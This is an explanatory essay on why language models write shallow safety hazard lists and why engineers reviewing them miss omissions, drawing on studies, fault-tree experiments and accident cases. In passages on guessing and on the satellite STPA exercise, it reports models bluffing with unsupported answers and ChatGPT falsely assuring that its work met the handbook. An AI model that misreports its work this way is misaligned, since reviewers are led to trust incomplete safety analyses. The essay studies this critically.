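Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of text, so that it gives high probability to words likely to come next. They call the result a base model.

Suppose that the collection includes 1,000 safety reports on water heaters, of which 600 mention thermometer failure. Only 20 of the heaters have the thermometer in the outlet pipe, as in the tank described earlier. Ten of those 20 reports mention that the tank can overheat while the outlet is shut, and no other report does. (All these numbers are invented.)

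| Prompt describes | Reports mentioning thermometer failure | Reports mentioning the closed outlet |
|---|---|---|
| A water heater | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| A water heater with the thermometer in the outlet pipe | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

A model that reproduced these shares would rank thermometer failure first in both cases, and with the shorter prompt it would hardly ever mention the closed outlet. The shares reflect how often people write about a hazard, not how dangerous it is in this tank.

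But predicting text doesn't in itself make a list generic. A perfect predictor would use the thermometer's position, which would make it 50 times as likely to list the closed outlet. In practice, 20 reports are not much to learn from. For a new design there may be none, so the model would have to work out the hazard from the physics.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found signs of this frequency effect outside engineering. When they asked models to name a US state, the models repeatedly gave states such as California and Texas, though any state would have been a correct answer. They then asked Claude 4 Sonnet to list states with a probability for each. Averaged over ten trials, the probabilities came close to how often each name appears in RedPajama, a public collection of training text.

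Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for hazards, so this explanation is still an inference. The errors in SAFARI, the car benchmark, are consistent with it. Wu and colleagues report that models often identified the malfunction but left out road curvature, slippery surfaces, poor visibility or the surrounding traffic. In the satellite exercise, ChatGPT also seems to have combined phrases from old published examples.

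### Tuning on people's preferences

Developers usually train a base model first on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and then on people's judgements of which answers are better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that people prefer familiar wording even when it is no more correct.

Researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. The researchers used two base models to measure how typical each answer's wording was, and found that the more typical answers tended to get higher helpfulness ratings.

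Their formula for the reward that an answer earns in tuning is, leaving out a noise term,

reward = true usefulness + α × log(probability under the base model).

A positive α means that raters favour typical text. The estimates were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the base model. Tuning also includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the base model. Among equally useful answers, the tuned probability is then proportional to

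(base probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β.

Because γ is greater than 1, common answers become more common and rare ones rarer. Suppose a base model, asked for one cause of overheating, names thermometer failure 60% of the time, a stuck switch 30% and the closed outlet 10%. If α equals β, then γ is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing by their total gives about 78%, 20% and 2%.

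This depends on the answers being equally useful. If raters recognized the closed outlet as the more valuable answer, the usefulness term would raise its odds. In this example, an advantage of about 1.8β would restore its original odds against thermometer failure. A rater who has never thought about where the thermometer is would have no reason to give the closed outlet that advantage. But this is a guess about raters, since the study didn't use hazard lists.

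Preference tuning also accounts for only part of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues measured how much poems differed from each other at successive training stages of Tulu 3, a family of models with a published version for each stage. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference tuning, so about 70% of the drop came before preference tuning. Some of the drop may not be a real loss of variety, because base models follow instructions poorly and can get a high score by going off topic.

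Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always make a model's output less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that output can end up too varied or too uniform, depending on the model and the data. The effect on hazard lists would have to be measured for each model.

### Why different models give similar answers

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a prompt was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers. Two models in the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help. The researchers don't claim to know why, but suggest that the models may share training data or have been trained on text written by other models.

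The 0.8 threshold is weaker evidence than it looks, for much the same reason as the similarity scores for HAZOP worksheets. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of them also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. But neither study collected human answers to the same prompts, so the results don't show whether models resemble each other more than people do.

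Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label the ideas in 750 metaphors for time written by 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. Most of the 36 other comparisons, which included a pickpocket and a glacier, were rare. Of the 37 comparisons, 26 appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors.

Hazard prompts nearly always ask for a list, which makes rare ideas more likely to appear. In the *Verbalized Sampling* study, people rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4. Jokes requested one at a time scored 1.83, and jokes requested as a list scored 2.93. Also asking for each joke's probability, as *Verbalized Sampling* recommends, raised the score only to 3.01. The list helped much less for poems, which scored 1.90 one at a time, 2.07 as a list and 2.39 as a list with probabilities.

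*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found even less benefit from adding probabilities. On simple questions with many right answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the answers within 100 attempts when simply asked for all of them, compared with 77.6% when given the original probability prompt. Studies that request one poem or joke at a time may therefore overstate how much tuning narrows a hazard list.

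Shared training could explain why the four chatbots' hazard lists for bath toys overlapped so much and all missed leaking battery acid. But the lists would also be similar because any good list should include the most obvious ways a toy can hurt a child. Lists from people who hadn't seen the chatbots' answers would help separate the two explanations.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Invented clause numbers and unsupported ratings may have a different cause. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training leads models to make some false statements and that the usual tests then discourage answers such as "I don't know".

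Some errors concern facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays and the clause numbers discussed earlier. According to the researchers' analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Other errors arise because a model has learned a pattern poorly. ChatGPT's claim that the inflow valve has no effect on the water's temperature looks like one of these, since applying basic physics would have corrected it.

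Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right is worth 0.3 points on average, so guessing is better than leaving a blank. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would be worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and a blank would be better. Developers who tune a model to do well under the usual scoring therefore reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

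Hazard benchmarks can create the same incentive. SAFARI scores ratings by accuracy and macro-F1, so a model gets no credit for replying that the scenario omits a distance needed for the rating. Tuning a model to score well on SAFARI would teach it to give a rating every time.

This could also explain some of the unearned certainty. Kalai and colleagues argue that base models should be fairly well calibrated by one measure. A model might therefore give C3 a probability of 53% and C1 most of the rest, while the worksheet shows only "C3". It is unknown whether tuned models keep this calibration when they rate hazards.

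The link between test scoring and hazard lists is also an inference. The nearest evidence comes from the STPA tool built by Tetteh and colleagues, who added their principles for the analysis to the prompt, including instructions to fabricate nothing, disclose limitations and ask for clarification. On 20 adversarial test prompts, the average safety score rose from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had no such effect. Specific instructions may therefore counteract some of the tendency to bluff. But the researchers' text scanner agreed only modestly with a language model used as a second judge (kappa = 0.39), and cautious wording can score well on a text scanner even if the analysis is no better.

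### Facts missing from the prompt

An engineering team can consult drawings, lists of operating modes and the people who run the plant at night. A chatbot often gets only a paragraph of description, so some omissions are unavoidable however good its training. It is still unknown how many of the omissions in published lists occur because the model lacked a fact, rather than because it didn't use a fact it had or didn't ask a question.

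The closest test on hazard analysis is in *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that writes hazard scenarios for household robots. *ARGOS* compared three prompts on 48 situations, such as a robot delivering hot soup while a child plays nearby. The first prompt gave the situation and the robot's capabilities. The second added instructions to reason in three steps about the objects, their movements and the consequences. The third, the system's own prompt, instead added physical attributes, such as a child's sudden sideways movements, from an expert-written collection.

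Gemini 3 Pro scored the scenarios from 1 to 10 on how well they uncovered rare or hidden hazards. Three people scored a sample of 108 scenarios in the same way, without knowing which prompt produced each one.

| Prompt | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o | Sample scored by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.73 | 6.51 | 6.43 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 6.57 | 5.35 | 5.29 |
| Physical attributes | 8.21 | 7.90 | 7.26 |

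Some of the added facts were ordinary knowledge. In one situation with a rose and a balloon, the model given the plain prompt limited the robot's speed, as if the rose were any other obstacle. When the prompt mentioned thorns, the model instead limited the force of the robot's arm, because a thorn can pop a balloon at any speed. The model's training data almost certainly included the fact that roses have thorns, but the model didn't use that fact until it was in the prompt.

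However, the experiment changed more than the facts. The ARGOS prompt required the hazard to arise from the interaction of two named risk factors, and that instruction alone could raise a score for hidden hazards. The experts had also done part of the analysis in advance by choosing attributes that matter for safety.

Longer prompts don't necessarily help. In a later step, where the model wrote safety requirements, Chen and colleagues gave it text from safety standards but not the physical attributes. The requirements scored 6.90 for sound logic, compared with 7.28 when the model was given neither. The researchers attribute the drop to the model inventing conflicting trigger conditions to satisfy the standards. The difference is small, since individual scores typically varied by about two points, but it doesn't support the idea that a standard can replace a description of the system.

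Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, has a tool that expands a short description of a system into a fuller one for people to review before the tool proposes any hazards. The institute reports better results on one limited manufacturing case. The tool also retrieves safety knowledge and restricts what the model may do, so the fuller description may not account for all of the improvement.

Missing facts can't explain every shallow entry, as the dropped 33-metre gap in SAFARI shows.

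### Forms with no blank cells

A template can produce duplicates even when the model understands the system. Tetteh and colleagues' software would give the water tank's controller eight slots. One covers failing to send "heater off" when the tank is hot, and another covers continuing "heater on" for too long. Both describe a heater that stays on in a hot tank, so a model that fills both slots will probably repeat itself. Similarly, if the severity column is compulsory, the model has to enter a grade even when the description gives no basis for one.

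Models don't always pad an empty cell. ChatGPT's product-safety table, for example, included "None" rows. Tetteh and colleagues also allow "not applicable" in a slot, with a reason, but they don't compare this with a version in which every slot must contain a hazard. A search found no other study that makes this comparison, so the effect of compulsory cells is plausible but unmeasured.

Tetteh and colleagues use fixed cells so that coverage doesn't depend on the model listing every type of unsafe command on its own. Without the cells, the list might have fewer duplicates but skip whole categories.

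### "It only predicts words"

The common explanation for all these faults, that a language model only predicts words, is too broad, because in 2026 models trained to predict words also solve hard problems in mathematics and programming. Similarly, Kalai and colleagues' analysis of false statements doesn't depend on models producing one word at a time, and they note that human speakers do this too.

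A useful explanation has to account for how listing hazards differs from solving a mathematics problem. A mathematics problem usually contains the facts needed to solve it and specifies what to find. It is easy to calculate how long the heater takes to bring the tank from 60 to 90 °C when someone requests it, but the instruction "List the hazards" doesn't require that calculation, and "thermometer failure" is an acceptable reply. Developers can also check many mathematical answers automatically and train a model on the results, but nobody has an answer key that proves a hazard list complete.

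The ARGOS results support this account. With DeepSeek, step-by-step reasoning raised the score for physical realism from 7.98 to 8.53, but the score for hidden hazards fell slightly. The human reviewers described some of the reasoned output as "Correct Nonsense". One answer about delivering hot water returned six times to the risk of slipping. The reasoning seems to have made the scenarios more realistic without making them more specific.

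Wu and colleagues also found that written reasoning generally lowered the scores for connecting a hazardous event to its scenario, though those scores differed little between answers. Neither result shows that reasoning can't help. Chen and colleagues imposed a fixed routine on models that weren't the strongest available, and a stronger model might address the shut tap without being prompted.

### Telling the explanations apart

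Researchers could change one thing at a time and see which faults respond. For the water tank, the tests might be:

| Change | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|
| Move the thermometer into the tank | The list hardly changes, which suggests that the model is describing water heaters in general |
| State the thermometer's position where the prompt had left it out | The closed outlet appears, which points to a missing fact |
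| Compare the base, fine-tuned and preference-tuned versions of one model | Rare hazards disappear at a particular stage of tuning |
| Say that a wrong rating costs more than a blank | Blanks replace mostly wrong ratings, which suggests that the model had been guessing |
| Make the cells optional | Duplicates and unsupported ratings fall, while the real hazards remain |

Researchers comparing training stages would have to give a base model the opening of a safety report to continue, because it may not follow an instruction to list hazards. The penalty for wrong ratings would test only whether a prompt can discourage guessing. To find out whether test scoring caused the habit, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

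Adding two prompts to Chen and colleagues' experiment would separate the effect of the facts from that of the instruction. One would supply only the physical attributes, and the other would only ask for an interaction. If neither prompt improved the scenarios but the original combination did, the model would need both the facts and the instruction to connect them.

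## Why do reviewers overlook the faults?

Reviewers can check a wrong entry because it is on the page, but they have to think of an omitted hazard unprompted. This probably explains much of what they miss, and a polished draft, a long list or a short deadline may lead them to miss more. Most of the evidence comes from other tasks, and nobody seems to have run a controlled experiment on safety engineers reviewing a language model's hazard list.

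### Checking and searching

Suppose that a draft has 5 wrong entries and 10 omissions, and that a reviewer catches 80% of the wrong entries but only 10% of the omissions. (These numbers are invented.)

| | In the draft | Caught | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entries | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Omissions | 10 | 1 | 9 |

The reviewer has corrected five things and nearly everything on the page is now right, so the review feels thorough, but nine hazards are still missing. The reviewer sees only the "caught" column, which would look the same if the draft had started with one omission instead of ten.

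More checking of the same kind doesn't help much. A reviewer who caught every wrong entry would still leave nine hazards out. A second reviewer with the same catch rates, working independently, would reduce the wrong entries to 0.2 on average but the omissions only to 8.1. Finding more than half of the omissions would take seven such reviewers. Real reviewers would probably do worse, because they read the same draft and tend to think of the same additions.

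Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, a review of psychological research for engineers, similarly distinguishes finding errors from noticing omissions. He expects experts to be fairly reliable at finding errors in an analysis, because they look for cues that something is wrong and people are good at using cues. Omissions are harder to notice. An expert who judges an analysis to be complete is probably relying on how complete and incomplete analyses of similar systems have looked in the past. This is Strigini's interpretation of the research, and he didn't measure how many errors or omissions reviewers catch.

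He also argues that people become expert at a judgement only if they see many cases and find out the right answers. Reviewers get little such feedback on omissions. If a reviewer wrongly deletes an entry, a colleague may object the same day, but a reviewer who approves an incomplete list may not learn of the gap for years, or ever if the missing hazard doesn't cause an accident.

Reviewers can't rely on feeling sure, either. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes experiments in which people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time, although those odds imply 99%. Experts can be overconfident too. In another study the paper describes, seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could go before the clay under it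 failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none of the seven ranges did.

### Branches missing from a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and branches into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people noticed when parts were missing from a fault tree for a car that fails to start. They describe the experiment again in their 1980 paper.

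One group of college students saw the full tree. Its six named branches covered the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism, and a seventh covered "all other problems". A second group's tree lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and a third group's lacked the battery, fuel and other-engine branches. All three groups were told that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. The students then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

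Students who saw the full tree assigned 7.8 failures in 100 to "all other problems" and another 39 to starting, ignition and mischief combined. Students who didn't see those three branches should therefore have assigned about 46.8 to "all other problems", but they assigned only about 16. So about 8 of the 39 failures from the missing branches ended up in the catch-all, and the students spread the other 31 or so over the three branches they could see.

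A second study gave the same result. It also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought a starting failure of any kind was less likely. If the same holds for hazard lists, an omission hides one hazard and can also make the whole system look safer.

Slovic and colleagues report that professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. In a later experiment, reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject still failed to adjust fully, but they were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less.

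Another follow-up, *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, compared three explanations for the effect:

- *Availability.* People find it hard to bring a cause to mind when its branch is missing.
- *Ambiguity.* Some causes fit under more than one branch, so a flat battery could reasonably move to "starting system" when the battery branch disappears.
- *Credibility.* People assume that whoever drew the tree would not have left out anything important.

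In the experiment, availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity added to it when the categories overlapped. People had clear expectations of what a credible tree looks like, but these accounted for none of the effect. If that carries over to hazard lists, telling reviewers to distrust the draft won't be enough, because the missing hazards still won't come to mind.

This result may not fully apply to reviews, because the students were asked to divide up 100 failures, not to find missing branches. A reviewer asked what is missing might do better. The experiment also treats the full-tree group as the standard, although spelling out a cause can itself lead people to overestimate it. The gap between the groups shows that the diagram influenced their judgement, but without repair records we can't tell which group was closer to the truth.

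### Twenty-two prompts for two hazards

The satellite exercise mentioned earlier is the most detailed account of someone supervising a chatbot through part of a hazard analysis. In *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, Thomas (2024) gave ChatGPT the *STPA Handbook*, which he had co-written, and asked for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. The model is well out of date, so the exercise is mainly useful for what it shows about the reviewer's job.

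ChatGPT's first answer listed component malfunctions, such as a fault in the thermal control system. Thomas told it to follow the handbook's format and to treat the satellite as the system. The new list still consisted of component failures, but it came with the false assurance that "These hazards follow the STPA guideline".

ChatGPT usually made the smallest change that would satisfy the latest correction and left related mistakes alone until Thomas pointed them out. When he asked it to start again, it kept editing its original answer. It applied criteria from the handbook when he reminded it of them, then dropped them later in the chat. Explaining the concept behind a mistake had little effect, while dictating the exact words to change worked well but took a long time.

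After 22 prompts, about two hours and 6,400 words, ChatGPT had produced two acceptable hazards, each one sentence long. Thomas compares them with three hazards from earlier human analyses: a satellite exposes people or sensitive equipment to harmful emissions, enters an unstable or unrecoverable orbit, or can't collect or return its mission data. ChatGPT had therefore still missed at least one of the three.

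Thomas says that someone learning STPA typically needs one to three rounds of feedback and 10 to 20 minutes for the same work. He concludes from this that ChatGPT took about ten times as long as a person. But the learner also spends 20 to 30 minutes studying the method beforehand. Including that time, a beginner would take 30 to 50 minutes, and ChatGPT took only about two and a half to four times as long. The human figures are also typical values, and no group of learners did the satellite exercise for comparison.

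He says he chose simple, natural prompts because other people had been proposing them, and that he didn't test specialized prompting. Better prompts might have saved much of the two hours. Raeisdanaei and colleagues later supplied worked examples and got far better marks for GPT-4o's output, though some of their marking was generous.

### The reviewer as a controller

Thomas then applied STPA to the review itself. In his model, the reviewer is the controller and ChatGPT is the controlled process. The reviewer can give instructions, make corrections and accept results. The feedback to the reviewer consists of ChatGPT's proposed hazards, its conclusions when asked to review its own work, and its assurances that all is well. The dangerous actions include giving inadequate instructions, accepting a wrong or incomplete result, and failing to correct one.

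Even a competent reviewer might do any of these things because of misleading feedback. When a human learner corrects a sentence, that is fair evidence that they understood the point, and a good learner will fix similar mistakes without being told. In the satellite exercise, a correction showed only that ChatGPT had changed the sentence, not that it had understood the point. ChatGPT could also accurately list the common mistakes in the handbook and then wrongly claim to have avoided them. A reviewer who took the list as a sign of understanding would stop checking too soon.

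The reviewer gets accurate information about the wording and mistakes it for information about the analysis. The water tank's controller went wrong in much the same way, even though the thermometer was accurate.

Thomas adds that some of ChatGPT's mistakes may differ from those of human learners. Experienced STPA teachers look for the usual human errors, so the cues Strigini describes may be the wrong ones for finding ChatGPT's mistakes.

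This analysis identifies ways a review could fail but doesn't measure how often they happen. Thomas caught the errors because he already knew what a correct answer looked like. He thinks most of ChatGPT's results would have seemed reasonable to people without formal training in STPA. That is believable, but he didn't show the results to any such people.

### Fluent text

Reviewers can reasonably treat a tidy, well-worded analysis by a human author as a sign of care, since people who rush often leave gaps. But a language model produces neat headings and complete sentences whether or not the content uses any fact about the system. If experts judge completeness partly by appearance, as Strigini suggests, they will tend to accept a neat draft even when it uses no such facts.

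No published experiment seems to isolate this effect for hazard lists. Software gave high similarity scores to HAZOP scenarios that were mostly invalid, which shows that a text can resemble an expert's without being sound, but not that the resemblance would mislead a person. The product-safety experts gave ChatGPT's lists their highest mark for completeness without a reference analysis to compare them with, and may also have been swayed by appearances.

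A well-organized explanation doesn't always impress people, at least when they have a specific question to answer about it. In the household-robot study by Chen and colleagues, people judged how well each scenario uncovered hidden hazards, and they scored the step-by-step answers below the plain ones. To test the effect of fluency alone, researchers would have to give reviewers the same hazards in polished and rough wording.

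### Anchoring on the first draft

People's judgements tend to stay close to the first figure or idea they see, even when they have reason to move away from it. Psychologists call this anchoring. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) asks whether AI drafts have this effect on safety engineers. Siddique uses the term "competence shadow" for the way a draft that covers only part of the problem narrows an engineer's thinking.

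His main example is a humanoid robot that cares for elderly people at home. A model trained on general robotics literature might group the hazards under mechanical failure and collisions. An engineer who starts from that list will readily think of more mechanical failures and collisions, but neither heading leads the engineer to consider how a person with dementia might react to the robot, such as by not responding to a warning signal.

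The shallow list of causes for the water tank could have the same effect. An engineer could improve every entry, by adding which way the thermometer drifts or how the heater switch sticks, without getting any closer to identifying the closed outlet.

The closest direct evidence is the fault-tree experiment, in which the branches people were shown affected their estimates. Siddique also cites Green and Chen (2019), who found that algorithmic recommendations anchor people's judgement even when presented as advice. Neither study used a hazard list from a language model.

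He also suggests that a reviewer who does think of a missing hazard may still leave it out, after wondering why a system that has processed so many safety analyses didn't mention it. When the draft does include the reviewer's idea, the reviewer will feel confirmed. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it in safety engineering, and some reviewers presumably enjoy finding what the model missed.

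### Automation bias

Reviewers also have to divide their time between checking the draft and looking for what it lacks. Siddique argues that they tend to favor checking because it has an end and shows visible progress, whereas a search may take an afternoon and turn up nothing. He puts checking at 60% to 70% of engineers' effort. The preference for checking fits earlier research on automation bias, but the percentages are his own estimate.

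Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), one of the works he draws on, traces automation bias to how people allocate attention rather than to carelessness. If that is right, telling engineers to be careful may only make them check the existing rows harder.

Siddique's best evidence that AI assistance can make skilled professionals perform worse is a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants. On tasks beyond what the AI could do well, AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points. But consultants aren't safety engineers, and the drop doesn't show whether people trusted the wrong answer, searched less or both.

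Safety experts don't accept everything that models write. Siddique also cites a 2024 study by Charalampidou and colleagues, in which about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA needed expert correction. In the study by Nair and colleagues, radiotherapy experts rejected nearly a quarter of the failures that models had proposed. Both figures cover only entries that the models had written, so they fit the idea that reviewers are good at checking but don't measure how well reviewers search for missing entries.

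Siddique concludes that the mechanisms suppress independent judgement in ways that engineers "cannot consciously resist". But he also cites Buçinca and colleagues, who found that "cognitive forcing functions" significantly reduced people's over-reliance on AI. These are features of a procedure that make people think for themselves, such as having to commit to an answer before they see the machine's. People may find it hard to resist a draft's influence by willpower, but the design of the task can reduce that influence.

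### Too many rows and too few hours

Liang and Sin's HAZOP workflow produced about 200 rows. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each would need about 6 hours and 40 minutes. A two-hour meeting allows about 36 seconds per row, which is enough to notice an odd phrase but not to work out what happens to the pressure when a particular valve closes.

Thomas's analysis includes this problem. A reviewer who receives many results quickly may fall back on quick rules, such as flagging any well-known human error and otherwise moving on to the next row that looks obviously flawed. Entries that are wrong in an unfamiliar way then get through, and nobody checks for omissions because there is always another row to read. If half of the 200 rows are duplicates, the reviewer also spends an hour of the meeting on them and may come away thinking the list is exhaustive.

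Managers can add to the pressure. Siddique reports that some vendors and consultants promise to cut the effort of certification by 60% to 80%. A manager who has watched a model draft an analysis in minutes has a reason to shorten the schedule, for example from 40 hours to 24. The document doesn't show that the review was less thorough, so nothing discourages the manager from shortening the next one too, a pattern Siddique calls a ratchet.

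Thomas and Siddique argued for these accounts of volume and time pressure, but neither tested them on reviewers. Fewer hours don't always mean a worse analysis, as the faster STPA team at the fertilizer plant showed. But the two teams there used different methods, so the comparison can't show what happens when a team has less time for the same review.

### What the effects might add up to

Siddique combines the effects he describes in a mathematical model. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, of which an engineer working alone would find 85 and a language model finds 65. If reviewing the language model's draft did not reduce the engineer's ability to find hazards, the engineer would find 85% of the 35 missing hazards, or about 30, for a total of 95.

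Siddique then assumes that each effect leaves the engineer with a fraction of that ability, and multiplies the fractions. The totals below are cumulative.

| Effect added | Fraction of ability left by this effect | Hazards found in total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 95 |
| The draft narrows the engineer's thinking | 0.8 | 89 |
| Most of the effort goes into checking | 0.3 | 72 |
| The engineer drops ideas that the draft lacks | 0.7 | 70 |
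| Managers shorten the schedule | 0.6 | 68 |

The combined fraction is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.10. The engineer therefore finds only 3 of the 35 missing hazards. This brings the total to 68, below the 85 that the same engineer would have found without help. To reach 85, the engineer would have to find 20 of the 35.

Siddique states that the fractions are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. With these fractions, a reviewer would find about 9% of omissions. This is close to the 10% assumed at the start of this section, but both numbers are invented, so their agreement is not evidence for either.

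The result depends most on the 0.3 for effort, which accounts for 17 of the 27 hazards lost between the top and bottom rows. That figure assumes that engineers find hazards in proportion to the time they spend searching. If they find most of what they will find early on, 30% of the time could leave them with much more than 30% of their ability. The order of the rows also matters. The shorter schedule seems to account for only two of the lost hazards because it comes last, when little ability remains to lose. On its own, it would reduce the total from 95 to 83.

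The published arithmetic also contains a slip. Siddique says that a draft must find at least 74% of the hazards for the reviewed list to match the unaided engineer's, but his formula gives about 84% with the same values. A draft would therefore have to be nearly as complete as the engineer's own list before reviewing it became as good as starting from nothing.

Two other ways of working give higher totals in the model. If the engineer makes a list first and then asks the AI for additions, the total is 90. If three engineers and the AI work separately and somebody merges their lists, it is 88. The 88 can't be compared fairly with the 68, because the 68 comes from a single engineer. Three engineers reviewing the AI's draft would reach 73 in the same model, so 15 points of the 20-point gap remain. These totals depend on further assumed values, including how often an engineer accepts the AI's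 suggestions.

Siddique calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers analyze hazards under each arrangement while researchers record how the engineers spend their effort, which findings they keep and what they discover on their own. Until someone runs such studies, the case for making a list before reading the draft rests mainly on the fault-tree experiments and studies of other kinds of work.

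Siddique points out that an FMEA table engineers reasoned out themselves can look identical to one they merely accepted from a model. He therefore suggests that independent assessors ask how the people and the AI divided the work, and which entries came from the model with only editorial changes. An assessor can check the answers only if the team kept a record, such as a dated copy of the list it made before anyone opened the model's draft.

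## What goes wrong once a shallow list is accepted?

A hazard missing from the list can go unaddressed in the design, and the paperwork built on the list makes the omission harder to notice. This has happened with analyses written by people. Nobody seems to have traced an accident to a list written by a language model, so the harm from generated lists is still an inference.

Suppose the water tank's designers accept "thermometer failure" as the main cause of scalding. They fit a second thermometer beside the first in the outlet pipe, and an alarm that sounds if the two readings differ by more than 5 °C. This deals with the listed fault, because the alarm sounds if one thermometer sticks at 40 °C while the other correctly reads 60 °C. But when the user shuts the outlet, both thermometers cool together and read 40 °C. The heater stays on, the alarm stays silent, and the matching readings appear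 to confirm each other.

If each thermometer has a 1 in 100 chance of reading dangerously low in a given year, and the faults are independent, the chance of both doing so is 1 in 10,000. The engineers record the hazard as controlled. Their figure is reasonable for thermometer failure, but it doesn't account for how often somebody leaves the tap shut. In this tank, the tap would be shut every night, so a decent test would probably expose the problem. An interaction that happened only once a year could pass the tests, and would then produce scalding water 10,000 times as often as the recorded figure implies.

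### Requirements inherit the gap

Engineers derive safety requirements, the conditions a design has to meet, from the hazards and causes they have listed. The STPA tool built by Tetteh and colleagues creates one slot for a safety constraint for every unsafe command the model has described, so an unsafe command the model missed gets no constraint. The tool also checks that the links between entries are complete, but it can't check a link to an entry that doesn't exist.

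For the tank, the requirement would be that the alarm sounds when the readings differ by more than 5 °C. The team tests the alarm and it works. A manager who sees that every requirement traces to a hazard and that the design passed every test may believe the tank is safe, when the tests have shown only that the design meets its requirements.

*Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes how a single test of the Boeing 787's batteries had a similar effect. In November 2006, their manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a nail through one cell to cause a short circuit and concluded that such a fault would not spread to other cells or start a fire. That conclusion influenced the design of the battery's enclosure and went into a risk assessment by Thales, which designed the subsystem. Boeing relied on Thales's assessment, and the US aviation regulator reviewed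 Boeing's.

The test had used a development unit below its maximum operating temperature, in a setup that didn't fully represent the aircraft. In January 2013, when the fleet had flown about 52,000 hours, batteries on two 787s failed and the fault did spread from cell to cell. Rae and Alexander report that the assessment had estimated a cell would vent smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours.

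### Effort follows the ranking

A high severity rating for "thermometer failure" might persuade the tank's designers to buy a better thermometer, although moving the old one into the tank would do more good. In the car case discussed earlier, one wrong controllability rating raised a hazard from ASIL B to ASIL D, which could divert work from hazards that needed it more. A ranking also compares only the hazards on the list. Even if every rating were correct, the manager would spend nothing on the closed outlet, which isn't listed, and would still believe that the budget was going where the risk was greatest.

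An Australian government program to insulate homes shows how a hazard can drop off a list that people wrote. In February 2009, industry representatives told officials that people had died in New Zealand while installing foil insulation. The officials and their consultants then held risk workshops, but the risk register they finalized in April left out training, competence and workplace safety. Early audits focused on fraud and mostly examined paperwork, and auditors inspected less than 1% of installations. Four installers died between October 2009 and February 2010, two of them by electrocution after metal staples were used with the foil.

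Rae and Alexander say the risk assessment effectively destroyed an existing awareness of danger. The same could happen to a team in which one plumber knows about closed outlets, if the team relies on a generated list instead of what its members know.

### A full table looks like a finished search

When a table has no empty cells, a reader may assume that someone considered and ruled out any hazard not listed. Tetteh and colleagues call their slots "completeness by construction", but the slots cover only the commands that the model has named. Their principles require the tool to disclose that its analysis may be incomplete, though a manager who receives only a summary might not see that warning.

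People can also write hazard analyses that seem more complete than they are. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had a blowout preventer, a device meant to seal the well in an emergency, and the risk assessment for its control system alone ran to 472 pages. The preventer failed in the 2010 disaster because the drill pipe had buckled and was hard to cut. The assessment had not considered this, and a later investigation found that most analyses of similar systems would probably miss it too. The assessment may never have been meant to cover the pipe, but someone who knew only its subject and length could easily assume it did.

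### Later projects copy the list

The Safety Mag's *Should we let AI author our safety documents?* describes consultants who copy entire safety programs from one company to another and use find-and-replace to change the name. Shallow entries are easy to reuse this way because they stay true when the name changes. Someone could copy "thermometer failure" unchanged from the water heater's file into the files for the next three products. A manager who found the same entries in all four files might believe that four teams had searched for hazards and agreed, when the entries all came from one model's answer to one prompt.

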